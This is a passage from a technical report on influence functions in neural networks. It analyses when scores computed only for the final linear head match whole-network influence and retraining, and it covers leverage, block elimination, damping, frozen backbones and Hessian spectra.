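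The first bracket is the error of the whole-network score, which is often large for the networks above. The second is the additional effect of leaving out the featurizer. An experiment that compares only head-only scores with retraining measures the sum, so a poor correlation doesn't show which bracket caused it. The brackets can also have opposite signs and cancel enough that the head-only score comes closer to retraining than the whole-network score does.

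## The head-only score and the retraining question it does answer

Kounavis and colleagues call the head-only score *classification influence* and warn, when they define it, that it doesn't measure the effect of removing a training point. The warning is correct for joint retraining, but the reason they give for it fails when training has reached a minimum. The correct reason also shows which kind of retraining the score does estimate.

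### Definition, motive and warning

Run every training input through the trained featurizer. Each $x_i$ becomes a feature vector $\hat v_i = F(\hat\varphi, x_i)$, and each training point $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ becomes a pair $\zeta_i = (\hat v_i, y_i)$. These pairs form a second dataset, on which you could train a head alone. Write $g_{w,i}$ for the entries of the gradient $g_i$ that belong to the head's parameters. The head-only score combines the head's gradients at the test and training points through the inverse of the head's Hessian block:

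$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{head}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac1n\, g_{w,\text{test}}^{\top}\, H_{ww}^{-1}\, g_{w,i}.$$

(The original has a minus sign in front and no factor $\frac1n$, like Koh and Liang's whole-network formula.) Because $H_{ww}$ is the curvature of the loss with the featurizer held fixed, the formula does not account for any change in the featurizer. Inverting $H_{ww}$ alone generally gives a different matrix from inverting all of $H$ and then taking the head's block.

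Kounavis and colleagues propose the score as an approximation to whole-network influence that takes less computation. They consider networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, of which only thousands are in the head, so the full Hessian has quadrillions of entries while the head's block has millions. They also derive a condition on the eigenvalues of $H$ under which the score is close to whole-network influence.

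They warn that these functions do not measure the change in parameters or test loss "when the training point $\zeta_p$ is absent". Their reason is that the classifier was trained on the original inputs as part of the complete network, not on the dataset of feature vectors.

### Whether the head was trained on the feature vectors

This is accurate as a history of training. The featurizer changed at every step, so the head received slightly different feature vectors each time, and the final set $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_n$ existed only after training ended.

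It seems to follow that training a new head on the final feature vectors would give a different head. But at a joint minimum every slope of the loss is zero, including the slopes for the head's parameters:

$$\nabla_w R(\hat\varphi, \hat w) = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_w L(z_j; \hat\varphi, \hat w) = 0.$$

This is exactly the condition for a minimum of the head's loss on the final feature vectors, with $\hat\varphi$ held fixed. If that loss is strictly convex in $w$, then $\hat w$ is its only minimum. The jointly trained head is therefore the same head you would get by freezing the featurizer and training a new one from scratch. The difference in training procedure does not affect the influence formula, which uses only the final weights.

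So the head-only score is an ordinary influence function for an ordinary convex problem. Repeat the standard derivation with $w$ as the only free parameters, and the result is

$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{head}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) \approx L(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\varphi, \hat w^{\text{head}}_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\varphi, \hat w),$$

where $\hat w^{\text{head}}_{-i}$ is the head refitted without the point. This is head-only retraining. Read literally, then, the warning is too strong. If you delete the pair $\zeta_i$ from the dataset of feature vectors and refit the head, the score does estimate the change in test loss. It doesn't estimate what happens if you delete $z_i$ from the original data.

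The difference lies in the features that the other points would have had. The stationarity argument applies equally to a network jointly retrained without $z_i$, so its head is also the best head for its own feature vectors. Put the two retrained heads side by side:

$$\hat w^{\text{head}}_{-i} = \arg\min_w \sum_{j\neq i} L(z_j; \hat\varphi, w), \qquad \hat w_{-i} = \arg\min_w \sum_{j\neq i} L(z_j; \hat\varphi_{-i}, w).$$

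Head-only retraining and full retraining both omit $z_i$, and both give exact minima. They differ only in the featurizer, since head-only retraining keeps $\hat\varphi$, which was trained with $z_i$, while full retraining produces $\hat\varphi_{-i}$, which was trained without it. The test input's features also differ between the two networks, so the predictions could differ even if the heads were identical. A better solver for $H_{ww}^{-1}$ brings the score closer to the result of head-only retraining, but it does not account for the change from $\hat\varphi$ to $\hat\varphi_{-i}$.

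### How closely the score tracks head-only retraining

Most of the gaps that Bae and colleagues found between influence scores and retraining disappear when you refit only the head, because its loss is strictly convex and L2 regularisation removes the need for extra damping. The exact inverse Hessian is also often practical to compute, though a ResNet50 head with 200,000 parameters has a Hessian block of 40 billion entries. If the head has converged, the main remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation.

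For a linear head with squared loss you can calculate that error exactly. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, give the formulas for self-influence, which they use to predict which examples an attacker could recognise as training data. Let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and let $e = y_i - \hat w^{\top}\hat v_i$ be the residual, the amount by which the head misses the label. The leverage of the point is

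$$h = \hat v_i^{\top}(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\hat v_i.$$

If you raise the label $y_i$ by 1 and refit the head, its prediction for $x_i$ rises by the leverage $h$. When $h$ is near 1, the prediction follows the point's own label almost completely, usually because few other points have feature vectors in a similar direction.

The loss here is $(y-\hat y)^2$ with no regularisation, so the head's gradient at the point is $-2e\,\hat v_i$ and its Hessian block is $\frac2n V^{\top}V$. Putting both into the head-only formula gives the influence estimate. A refinement called the Newton step uses the Hessian of the $n-1$ remaining points instead, which replaces $h$ with $h/(1-h)$. For the exact value, a standard identity gives the residual after refitting without the point, $e_{-i} = e/(1-h)$, and the loss change is $e_{-i}^2 - e^2$. The results are

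$$\underbrace{2e^2h}_{\text{influence estimate}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{2e^2h}{1-h}}_{\text{Newton-step estimate}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{e^2(2h-h^2)}{(1-h)^2}}_{\text{exact loss change}}$$

The constant predictor with labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a linear head with a single feature that always equals 1. Every point has leverage $\frac14$, and the point labeled 10 has residual 6. The three formulas give 18, 24 and 28 for this point; 18 and 28 are the estimated and true self-influence calculated earlier. The table shows how the estimates get worse as leverage rises, with the residual fixed at 1.

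| Leverage $h$ | Influence estimate | Newton-step estimate | Exact loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 | 99 |

If a point has leverage 0.9 and residual 1, refitting without it raises its residual to 10 and its loss from 1 to 100. The influence estimate captures less than 2% of this increase in loss, and the Newton step captures 18%. Leverage this high is rare when data are plentiful. If $V^{\top}V$ is invertible, the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of points, which is about 0.01 for a head with 512 features and 50,000 training examples. The points that do have high leverage are isolated examples, which are often the ones people are looking for.

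High leverage can also distort the ranking. A high-leverage point pulls the head towards its own label, which shrinks its residual and hence its score. Suppose the head would miss each of two points by 1 if it had not been fitted to that point, and the first has leverage 0.01 and the second 0.9. Their influence estimates are 0.0196 and 0.018, so the second point ranks lower. The true loss changes are 0.0199 and 0.99, which makes the second point about fifty times as influential.

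*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses an extreme case to illustrate how a model can reveal its training data. Each example in the dataset has one feature that no other example has. A linear model trained from zero gives that feature a nonzero weight only if the example was in the training set. Without regularisation, every point has leverage 1 and every residual is zero, so every influence estimate is zero. Yet deleting an example and retraining from zero changes the weight on its unique feature from nonzero to zero.

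Guo and colleagues also trace the Newton-step estimate's remaining error to approximating the change in loss by a straight line. Squared loss is exactly quadratic, so one Newton step gives the refitted head exactly, but the straight-line approximation drops the term $e^2h^2/(1-h)^2$. Computing the loss at the new parameters instead gives the exact result of head-only retraining.

For the parameters themselves, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give the exact change with the same correction for leverage. In this report's sign convention it is

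$$\hat w^{\text{head}}_{-i} - \hat w = -\frac{(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\hat v_i\, e}{1-h}.$$

The paper extends the formula to sets of points and to L2 regularisation, and notes that influence functions systematically underestimate the effect of sets and of highly influential points. For example, suppose two training points have identical features and labels, each with leverage 0.4 and residual 1. Deleting one raises the residual at those features only to 1.67, because the other point remains, and raises the loss there by 1.78. Deleting both raises the residual to 5 and the loss by 24. The sum of the two single-point effects, even when each is computed exactly, is only 3.56.

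Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, and Dorseuil and colleagues get similar formulas for a two-class head. With predicted probability $\hat p$ and a leverage $h$ that weights each point $j$ by $\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)$, the influence estimate is $(y-\hat p)^2h/(\hat p(1-\hat p))$, and the Newton step again divides it by $1-h$. Because the loss is no longer quadratic, a single Newton step ends slightly away from the refitted head. Guo and colleagues bound the size of the summed loss's gradient after the step. For feature vectors of length at most 1 and regularisation strength $\lambda$, it is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. This bound can be loose when $\lambda$ is small.

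### Heads that are not at their minimum

The argument depends on the head's gradient being zero, and in practice it often isn't. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that a model's final linear layer has rarely converged to a stationary point when training ends.

Early stopping is the simplest cause, and it produces the non-convergence gap described earlier. Koh and Liang show that if you remove a point and take a single Newton step from an unfinished model, the parameters move by approximately the usual influence term plus $-H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the leftover gradient of the training loss. The second term is the same whichever point you remove. So the score can still approximate the difference between two refitted heads, one with the point and one without, but not the difference between a refitted head and the unfinished one.

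Dropout changes the loss that the head minimises. At each training step it sets a random fraction $q$ of the features to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-q)$. For a linear head with squared loss, the average over this randomness is

$$(y - w^{\top}v)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_k w_k^2 v_k^2.$$

The second term acts as a penalty on large weights. A head trained to minimize this loss does not minimize the loss on the clean feature vectors, so the gradient and Hessian used in the simple formula are wrong unless they include the penalty.

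With data augmentation such as random crops and reflections, the head trains on many feature vectors for each photograph, but the score normally uses only the one from the original. Deleting a photograph means deleting all its variants, so the matching score averages the gradient and the Hessian over the augmentations used in training.

The training loss for some heads has no unique minimum. If a linear head can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow. In a softmax head, which turns one output per class into probabilities, you can add the same vector to every class's weights without changing any prediction. L2 regularisation fixes both problems, provided the score's Hessian and gradients include it.

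The usual remedy is to freeze the featurizer and go on training the head until its gradient is very close to zero. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, recommend this because their own method relies on the same stationarity. With a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the head, setting its gradient to zero and rearranging gives

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \hat v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial s_i},$$

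where $s_i = \hat w^{\top}\hat v_i$ is the head's raw output for point $i$. The output for a test input is then a sum over the training set, $\sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat v_i^{\top}\hat v_{\text{test}}$. Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value and interpret it as that training point's contribution to the prediction.

Even for the head alone, a representer value does not measure the effect of removing a training point. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, the constant predictor fitted to labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 predicts 3.96. The representer value of the 10 is 151, and the other three values are −74, −49 and −24. The four values add up to the prediction, but removing the 10 lowers it by only about 2, because refitting changes all the remaining coefficients. With a smaller $\lambda$, the values are larger in magnitude and cancel more.

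The refitting procedure is useful whichever score you compute afterwards. Yeh and colleagues train the network normally, then finish training the head with a more precise optimiser, such as L-BFGS or gradient descent with a line search. For the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took less than a minute, and the correlation between the reconstructed and actual outputs was almost 1.

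They offer one version that fits the head to the true labels and another, for a finished model whose behaviour you want to preserve, that fits it to that model's own outputs. A head-only leave-one-out score requires the true labels. If the targets are the model's outputs, deleting a point removes the model's prediction for that input from the fit, and the label has no direct effect.

Refitting can also change the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this complicates comparisons with other influence methods, since the methods may then be applied to models with different parameters. If joint training reached a minimum and you keep the same loss, refitting on the full data leaves the head where it was, so the size of any change reflects how far the head was from its minimum. The more the predictions change, the less well the score describes the original network. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe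 a variant of representer points by Sui and colleagues that avoids refitting by estimating how far the current parameters are from a stationary point and correcting for that distance.

### Frozen backbones

The webcam controller's featurizer was trained on one dataset, then frozen while the head was trained on a second. Removing an example from the second dataset therefore changes only the head, so head-only retraining is the same as leave-one-out retraining, and the head-only score estimates the full leave-one-out effect.

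Koh and Liang used a model of this kind. They froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, an image network, and trained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 images of each. They note that this is equivalent to logistic regression on the network's features. Surprisingly, some of the most helpful training images for recognising a particular fish were pictures of dogs.

They then tested how well they could steer this model's predictions by using influence gradients to choose changes to training images that were too small to see. They retrained the top layer after each round of changes. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering a single training image, chosen separately for each test image, flipped 335 of those 591 predictions. Altering two flipped 77% of them, and altering ten flipped all but one. They had to differentiate through the whole network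 to choose the changes, because changing an image's pixels changes its features, but the parameters below the top layer stayed fixed. This is good evidence that influence gradients can guide head-only retraining, although the experiment altered training images rather than deleting them.

A head-only score for one of those 1,800 images correctly estimates the effect of leaving the image out of the dog-and-fish training set. If the backbone also trained on that image, the score doesn't estimate the full leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of never using the image at all. The backbone may have trained on some of the images, because Koh and Liang took them from ImageNet and took the Inception weights from Keras, a software library whose standard weights for this network were learned from ImageNet. Anyone who fits a head to public images or text faces the same problem, because a large backbone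 may already have learned from them.

The distinction matters when someone asks for their data to be deleted. Guo and colleagues define *certified removal* as a guarantee that the model after deletion is statistically almost indistinguishable from one trained without the data. They provide it for linear models by taking a Newton step and hiding the small remaining error with noise added during training. Applying this method to the head is enough when the featurizer was trained only on public data. If the featurizer also learned from the private data, they require it to be trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect it.

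For the backbone's own training data, a head-only score is the wrong tool even when the backbone is frozen. A pretraining example never appears in the head's training loss, so there is no term to remove from it. Yet deleting the example would change the backbone, which changes every feature vector and therefore the best head. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, derive the effect through both stages. Let $G$ be the pretraining loss, averaged over $m$ examples, with Hessian $H_G$. Let $R$ be the later loss on which the head is trained, with its derivatives in the blocks $H_{ww}$ and $H_{w\varphi}$. Removing pretraining example $z$ first shifts the backbone by approximately

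$$\Delta\varphi \approx \frac1m\big[H_G^{-1}\nabla G_z\big]_{\varphi},$$

where $\nabla G_z$ is the gradient of that example's pretraining loss and the subscript selects the backbone's entries. The head then moves to the minimum for the new features, and the test loss changes by approximately

$$\Big(g_{\varphi,\text{test}}^{\top} - g_{w,\text{test}}^{\top}H_{ww}^{-1}H_{w\varphi}\Big)\,\Delta\varphi.$$

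The first term in the bracket is the direct effect of the changed features on the test prediction. The second is the effect of refitting the head to those features. Both terms are zero if the backbone doesn't change.

Many people use the pretrained backbone as a starting point and fine-tune all its parameters instead of freezing it. Chen and colleagues observe that if the fine-tuning loss were strongly convex, the starting point wouldn't matter, so the pretraining data would have no effect on the final model. To represent real networks' dependence on where they start, Chen and colleagues add a small penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. In their experiments, the resulting scores correlated well with actual effects. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses a similar penalty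 to trace the predictions of fine-tuned language models back to their pretraining data.

Full fine-tuning also removes the advantage that frozen backbones had for the second dataset, because each fine-tuning example now adjusts the features as well as the head. Its head-only score therefore omits part of its effect, as in a network trained jointly from scratch.

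## What the head-only score leaves out: the featurizer's share of the effect

The whole-network influence score equals the head-only score plus a term for the featurizer's response. Both scores come from the same kind of linear equations, so block elimination gives the extra term exactly. Statisticians use this standard method to separate the parameters they care about from the others.

### Splitting the whole-network score

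Write $g_{w,i}$ and $g_{\varphi,i}$ for the head's and the featurizer's entries in the gradient of training point $z_i$, and likewise for the test point. The influence function estimates the parameter change by solving $H\,\Delta\theta = \frac1n g_i$. In blocks, this is

$$\begin{aligned} H_{ww}\,\Delta w + H_{w\varphi}\,\Delta\varphi &= \tfrac1n\, g_{w,i},\\ H_{\varphi w}\,\Delta w + H_{\varphi\varphi}\,\Delta\varphi &= \tfrac1n\, g_{\varphi,i}. \end{aligned}$$

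The top line gives the change in the head:

$$\Delta w = \tfrac1n H_{ww}^{-1} g_{w,i} \;-\; H_{ww}^{-1}H_{w\varphi}\,\Delta\varphi.$$

Here $\frac1n H_{ww}^{-1} g_{w,i}$ is the change you would estimate for head-only retraining, and the rest is the head's adjustment to the new features. Substituting this into the bottom line leaves an equation for the featurizer alone, $S\,\Delta\varphi = \frac1n a_i$, with

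$$S = H_{\varphi\varphi} - H_{\varphi w}H_{ww}^{-1}H_{w\varphi}, \qquad a_i = g_{\varphi,i} - H_{\varphi w}H_{ww}^{-1}g_{w,i}.$$

The estimated change in test loss is $g_{w,\text{test}}^{\top}\Delta w + g_{\varphi,\text{test}}^{\top}\Delta\varphi$. Putting in both solutions gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}}) = \underbrace{\tfrac1n\, g_{w,\text{test}}^{\top}H_{ww}^{-1}g_{w,i}}_{\text{head-only score}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac1n\, a_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,S^{-1}a_i}_{\text{featurizer term}},$$

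where $a_{\text{test}}$ is the same expression as $a_i$ with the test point's gradients.

If we remove the point and refit the head with the featurizer frozen, the loss on the remaining points is at a minimum in the head's parameters, but its gradient in the featurizer's parameters is generally not zero. That gradient is $-\frac1n a_i$. It combines the removal of the point's own gradient with the change that the new head causes in the other points' gradients. We call $a_i$ the adjusted featurizer gradient.

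The matrix $S$, known as the Schur complement, is the curvature of the loss as the featurizer changes and the head keeps refitting to it. Refitting the head can only lower the loss, so $S$ never has more curvature than $H_{\varphi\varphi}$ in any direction. Dividing by this curvature gives how far the featurizer moves.

The vector $a_{\text{test}}$ is the rate at which the test loss changes as the featurizer changes, again with the head refitting. It equals the bracketed expression in Chen and colleagues' formula for a pretrained backbone, but in joint training every example can change the featurizer, whereas the later training example in their setting could not change the backbone.

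The adjusted gradient $a_i$ is easier to interpret with squared loss and the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of $H$. Let $j_i$ be the vector of derivatives of the prediction for $x_i$ with respect to the featurizer's parameters. If we fit a linear regression that predicts $j_i$ from the feature vector $\hat v_i$ across the training set, then $a_i$ is $-2e$ times the part of $j_i$ that the regression fails to predict, where $e$ is the point's residual. This result is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The featurizer term therefore includes only changes in the predictions that the head could not have produced by itself.

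### When the featurizer term matters

Many approximations set the cross block $H_{w\varphi}$ to zero. The featurizer term is then

$$\tfrac1n\, g_{\varphi,\text{test}}^{\top}H_{\varphi\varphi}^{-1}g_{\varphi,i},$$

which is usually not zero. A zero cross block means that, to first order, the head and the featurizer respond to the removal independently of each other. The featurizer still responds. Conversely, a training point with no featurizer gradient at all can have a featurizer term if the cross block isn't zero, because refitting the head changes the other points' gradients.

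When $H$ is positive definite, so is $S$. A point's featurizer term with itself, $\frac1n a_i^{\top}S^{-1}a_i$, is therefore never negative, and

$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{head}}(z_i,z_i) \le \mathcal{I}(z_i,z_i).$$

Head-only self-influence never exceeds whole-network self-influence, because adjusting more parameters lets the network's prediction move further from the removed point's label. Both quantities are first-order estimates, so the inequality may not hold when a nonlinear network is actually retrained.

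Leverage can be used to estimate the gap roughly. For squared loss and the Gauss-Newton matrix, the head-only estimate of self-influence is $2e^2h$. The whole-network estimate replaces $h$ with a larger leverage, computed from the derivatives of the prediction with respect to all the parameters. Without regularisation, the training points' leverages add up to the number of independent ways the parameters can change the training predictions. In the earlier example of a head with 512 features and 50,000 training points, the average leverage was about 0.01. If the featurizer can change those predictions in another 5,000 independent ways, the average rises to 0.11, and the typical head-only self-influence is then about a tenth of the whole-network value.

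The featurizer term between two different points can be positive or negative, because $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_i$ can point in opposing directions. Suppose two training points have head-only scores of 0.3 and 0.2 for some test image, and featurizer terms of −0.4 and 0.1. Their whole-network scores are then −0.1 and 0.3. This reverses the ranking, and the point that looked more helpful now looks harmful. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the magnitude of the featurizer term is at most the geometric mean of the two points' featurizer terms with themselves, so a point whose term with itself is very small can't have a large one with any other point.

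For a particular test point, the two parts can cancel or the featurizer term can happen to be zero, but the featurizer term is zero for every possible test point only if $a_i = 0$. When the test point is $z_i$ itself, the term is $\frac1n a_i^{\top}S^{-1}a_i$, which is positive unless $a_i$ is zero. For $a_i$ to be zero, either the point has no gradient at all, in which case the head-only score is zero too, or its featurizer gradient exactly matches the adjustment for the head. At a joint minimum the gradients of all the training points sum to zero, so the adjusted gradients do too, but individual points can still have large adjusted gradients.

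### Are the head's directions the flattest?

Kounavis and colleagues give a condition under which the head-only score is close to the whole-network score. Their Theorem 1 uses the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which form the rows of a matrix $Q$, and splits them and their eigenvalues into two groups:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} Q_C & \alpha\\ \beta & \gamma\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = Q^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}\Lambda_C & 0\\ 0 & \Lambda_F\end{pmatrix}Q.$$

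The top group has as many eigenvectors as the head has parameters. The left-hand columns hold these eigenvectors' coordinates along the head's parameters, and the right-hand columns hold their coordinates along the featurizer's. The theorem gives the exact ratio of the two scores in these terms. Kounavis and colleagues conclude that the ratio is close to 1 if the top group dominates the inverse Hessian and lies mostly along the head's parameters. Large eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian correspond to small eigenvalues of the Hessian, so the condition is that the head's directions are the flattest in the network.

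This makes sense, because if the featurizer's directions are all very steep, the featurizer hardly moves when you remove a point, and freezing it does little harm. But Kounavis and colleagues are wrong to describe $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as all negligible. Each row of $Q$ has length 1, so if $\beta$ is negligible then $\gamma$ can't be. The theorem instead needs $\gamma^{\top}\Lambda_F^{-1}\gamma$ to be small, which depends on the featurizer's eigenvalues being large.

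Those large eigenvalues then cause trouble elsewhere, because the head's block is

$$H_{ww} = Q_C^{\top}\Lambda_C Q_C + \beta^{\top}\Lambda_F\,\beta.$$

A small $\beta$ multiplied by a large $\Lambda_F$ need not be small. For example, a model might have one head parameter and one featurizer parameter, with eigenvalues 1 and 100. If the eigenvectors are tilted by about six degrees, so that $\beta = 0.1$, the head's curvature $H_{ww}$ is 1.99 instead of 1. For two points whose gradients lie entirely in the head, the head-only score is then about half the whole-network score. The larger the featurizer's curvature, the more closely the eigenvectors must align with the split between head and featurizer for the two scores to agree.

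Large networks can't meet the condition as stated. For example, a network with 11 million parameters, about 5,000 of them in the head, might be trained on 50,000 images in ten classes. Its Gauss-Newton matrix has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, one for each output on each training image. At least 10.5 million directions therefore have zero curvature, and at most about 5,000 of them can lie in the head. L2 regularisation gives all these directions the same small curvature $\lambda$, the lowest of any direction.

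The featurizer term may still be small. Moving along a completely flat direction changes none of the training predictions, so the training gradients have no component along that direction, and it adds nothing to the score. The term's size depends on how steep the featurizer is along the directions in which the training gradients point.

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) derives these directions for a simplified model in which each layer multiplies by a matrix. At the best fit, each hidden layer's curvature depends only on the average features of the classes. With ten classes and 512 units per layer, at most 100 of a layer's 262,144 directions have nonzero curvature, and the nonzero eigenvalues are equal in every hidden layer. Real networks only approximate this pattern.

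Measurements on trained networks are mixed:

- In *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the middle layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had largest eigenvalues closest to that of the whole network. A single layer's largest eigenvalue can't exceed the whole network's, so the steepest curvature was in the middle layers. This mildly favours the condition.
- *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) examined small ReLU networks with two hidden layers. By the end of training, all three layers contributed almost equally to the top eigenvectors. This counts against the condition, since the eigenvectors should separate the head from the featurizer.
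- In transformers, *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) found higher curvature in the layers that are most costly to remove, which tend to be early ones. That would make the late layers flatter, as the condition requires.
- *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found no clear trend from layer to layer in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. The type of component mattered much more. The normalisation layers were the steepest, and the embeddings, which turn words into vectors at the very bottom of the featurizer, were by far the flattest.

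None of these results comes close to testing the theorem. They mostly concern large eigenvalues or averages, while the inverse Hessian depends most on the small ones. They also don't show how the training gradients align with the flat directions.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They computed influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using the parameters of the MLP layers, which make up much of a transformer. They treated each layer as a separate block, so the whole score is the sum of the layers' contributions. On average the influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers, so any single layer would account for only a small part of it. The influential training texts also differed by layer. In the upper and lower layers they tended to share wording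 with the query, while in the middle layers they were related to it more abstractly.

This suggests that leaving out the lower layers changes the ranking as well as the scale. It is evidence about scores only, because Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, not against retraining. They also left out the output layer, so the result doesn't give the head's exact share.

### Comparing head parameters between two trainings

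The warning by Kounavis and colleagues also applies to changes in the parameters. Head-only influence doesn't measure how far the head's weights would move under joint retraining, because the formula for $\Delta w$ leaves out the head's adjustment to the new features. A more basic problem with comparing heads is that two jointly trained networks can have very different heads and make identical predictions.

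In the model $\hat y = w\varphi x$, setting $w = 2$ and $\varphi = 3$ gives the same output for every input as setting $w = 6$ and $\varphi = 1$. If training with a point ended at the first pair and training without it ended at the second, removing the point would triple the head's weight $w$ without changing any output. Similarly, in a ReLU network, you can multiply any feature by a positive number and divide its weight in the head by the same number without changing the output.

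L2 regularisation largely fixes the scale, because it prefers the featurizer and head weights to be balanced. It doesn't help with rotation. Suppose the last step of the featurizer is linear, $v = Uu$, where $u$ is the output of the layers below. For any rotation matrix $P$, replacing $U$ with $PU$ and $w$ with $Pw$ changes nothing:

$$(Pw)^{\top}(PU)u = w^{\top}P^{\top}P\,Uu = w^{\top}Uu.$$

Rotations preserve length, so the penalty doesn't change either. Two training runs with different seeds can end at different rotations of the same solution, and the difference between their heads then mostly reflects the rotation. Training from the same seed or from a warm start reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee that both runs end in the same coordinates.

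Even the estimated parameter change depends on the choice of coordinates. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) notes that if you rewrite a model in terms of $\theta' = M\theta$ for an invertible matrix $M$, the estimated change is also multiplied by $M$, so you can make its length as large or small as you like. The estimated change in test loss stays the same because the gradient is multiplied by $M^{-\top}$, which cancels the $M$.

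If you need to compare weights anyway, you can change the training objective so that it has only one solution. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference point $\theta'$, such as the initial parameters. A rotation changes the distance to $\theta'$, so rotated solutions are no longer equally good. Sun and Valaee replaced each network with its linear approximation around $\theta'$, for which the penalised loss has a unique minimum. When they removed 10% to 90% of the training data, their estimated parameters were close to the retrained ones.

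For an ordinary nonlinear network trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the estimates matched retraining better under a strong penalty and became unreliable as the penalty weakened. The strong penalty also lowered test accuracy. It keeps the parameters near their starting values, which limits how much the featurizer can learn and makes the network less like the ones this report is about.

### Flat directions, damping and the pseudo-inverse

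A gradual rotation moves the parameters through a continuous family of equally good fits. The loss is constant along that path, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse, even with L2 regularisation. Grosse and colleagues explain that there may then be no unique response to reweighting a training point, because several sets of parameters minimise the new loss equally well.

One way to repair the block formula in this case is to use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. Schioppa and colleagues show that this amounts to holding the parameters fixed along the flat directions. If neither gradient has a component along those directions, and $H_{ww}$ is still invertible, the formula keeps its form with the pseudo-inverse of $S$ in place of $S^{-1}$. Rotations meet the condition on the gradients because they leave the loss on every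 point unchanged.

Training may still move the parameters along the flat directions. The theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues includes this movement as an extra component, which depends on the history of the run and may never converge. In their regression on concrete strength, the gradients of the measured outputs had only a tiny component along the flat directions, so omitting the movement barely affected the predicted changes in output. That does not limit the error the omission can cause in an estimate of the head's weights.

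Damping is the more common fix. It adds $\lambda$ to the diagonals of $H_{ww}$ and $H_{\varphi\varphi}$ and does not change the cross block, and the formula then holds exactly with the new blocks. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, the inequality for self-influence also still holds, provided that both scores use the same $\lambda$. An undamped head-only score can easily exceed a heavily damped whole-network score.

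Damping also changes the featurizer's share of the score, because it shrinks the response much more along flat directions than along steep ones. If the important featurizer directions are flatter than the head's, damping brings the whole-network score closer to the head-only score, so some of their agreement would come from the damping.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) gives damping a more natural interpretation, as a limit on training time. If you train for $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $h$ responds in proportion to

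$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K h}}{h} \approx \frac{1}{h+\lambda}.$$

The two sides agree at zero curvature if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. In directions where the curvature $h$ is large, the featurizer finishes responding before training stops, so its response is about $1/h$. In very flat directions, it is still moving when training stops. On this reading, the damped featurizer term estimates how much the featurizer would respond in the available training time.

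The effect of damping depends on the scale of the features. In $\hat y = w\varphi x$, multiplying $\varphi$ by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but makes the curvature 100 times larger for $w$ and 100 times smaller for $\varphi$. A fixed $\lambda$ then suppresses the head's response less and the featurizer's response more, so two networks with identical predictions can have different featurizer shares in their damped scores.

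### Dropping only the cross-layer blocks

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much simplifying the Hessian reduces the accuracy of influence scores. They trained small tanh MLPs on Digits, a dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets of half the training data and retrained on each with 50 seeds, for 5,000 retrainings per setting. They used a pseudo-inverse without damping and treated eigenvalues with magnitude below $10^{-4}$ as zero.

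They simplified the Hessian in four steps and computed the LDS after each. They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, set the blocks between different layers to zero, approximated each remaining block with EK-FAC, and then used K-FAC, a cruder approximation. More accurate versions of the Hessian generally gave a higher LDS. The table shows how much of the total fall in LDS, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, came from dropping the cross-layer blocks.

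| What varied | Fixed settings | Values | Share of the total LDS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | width 16, 100 epochs | 1, 4, 8 | 8.8%, 25.0%, 26.3% |
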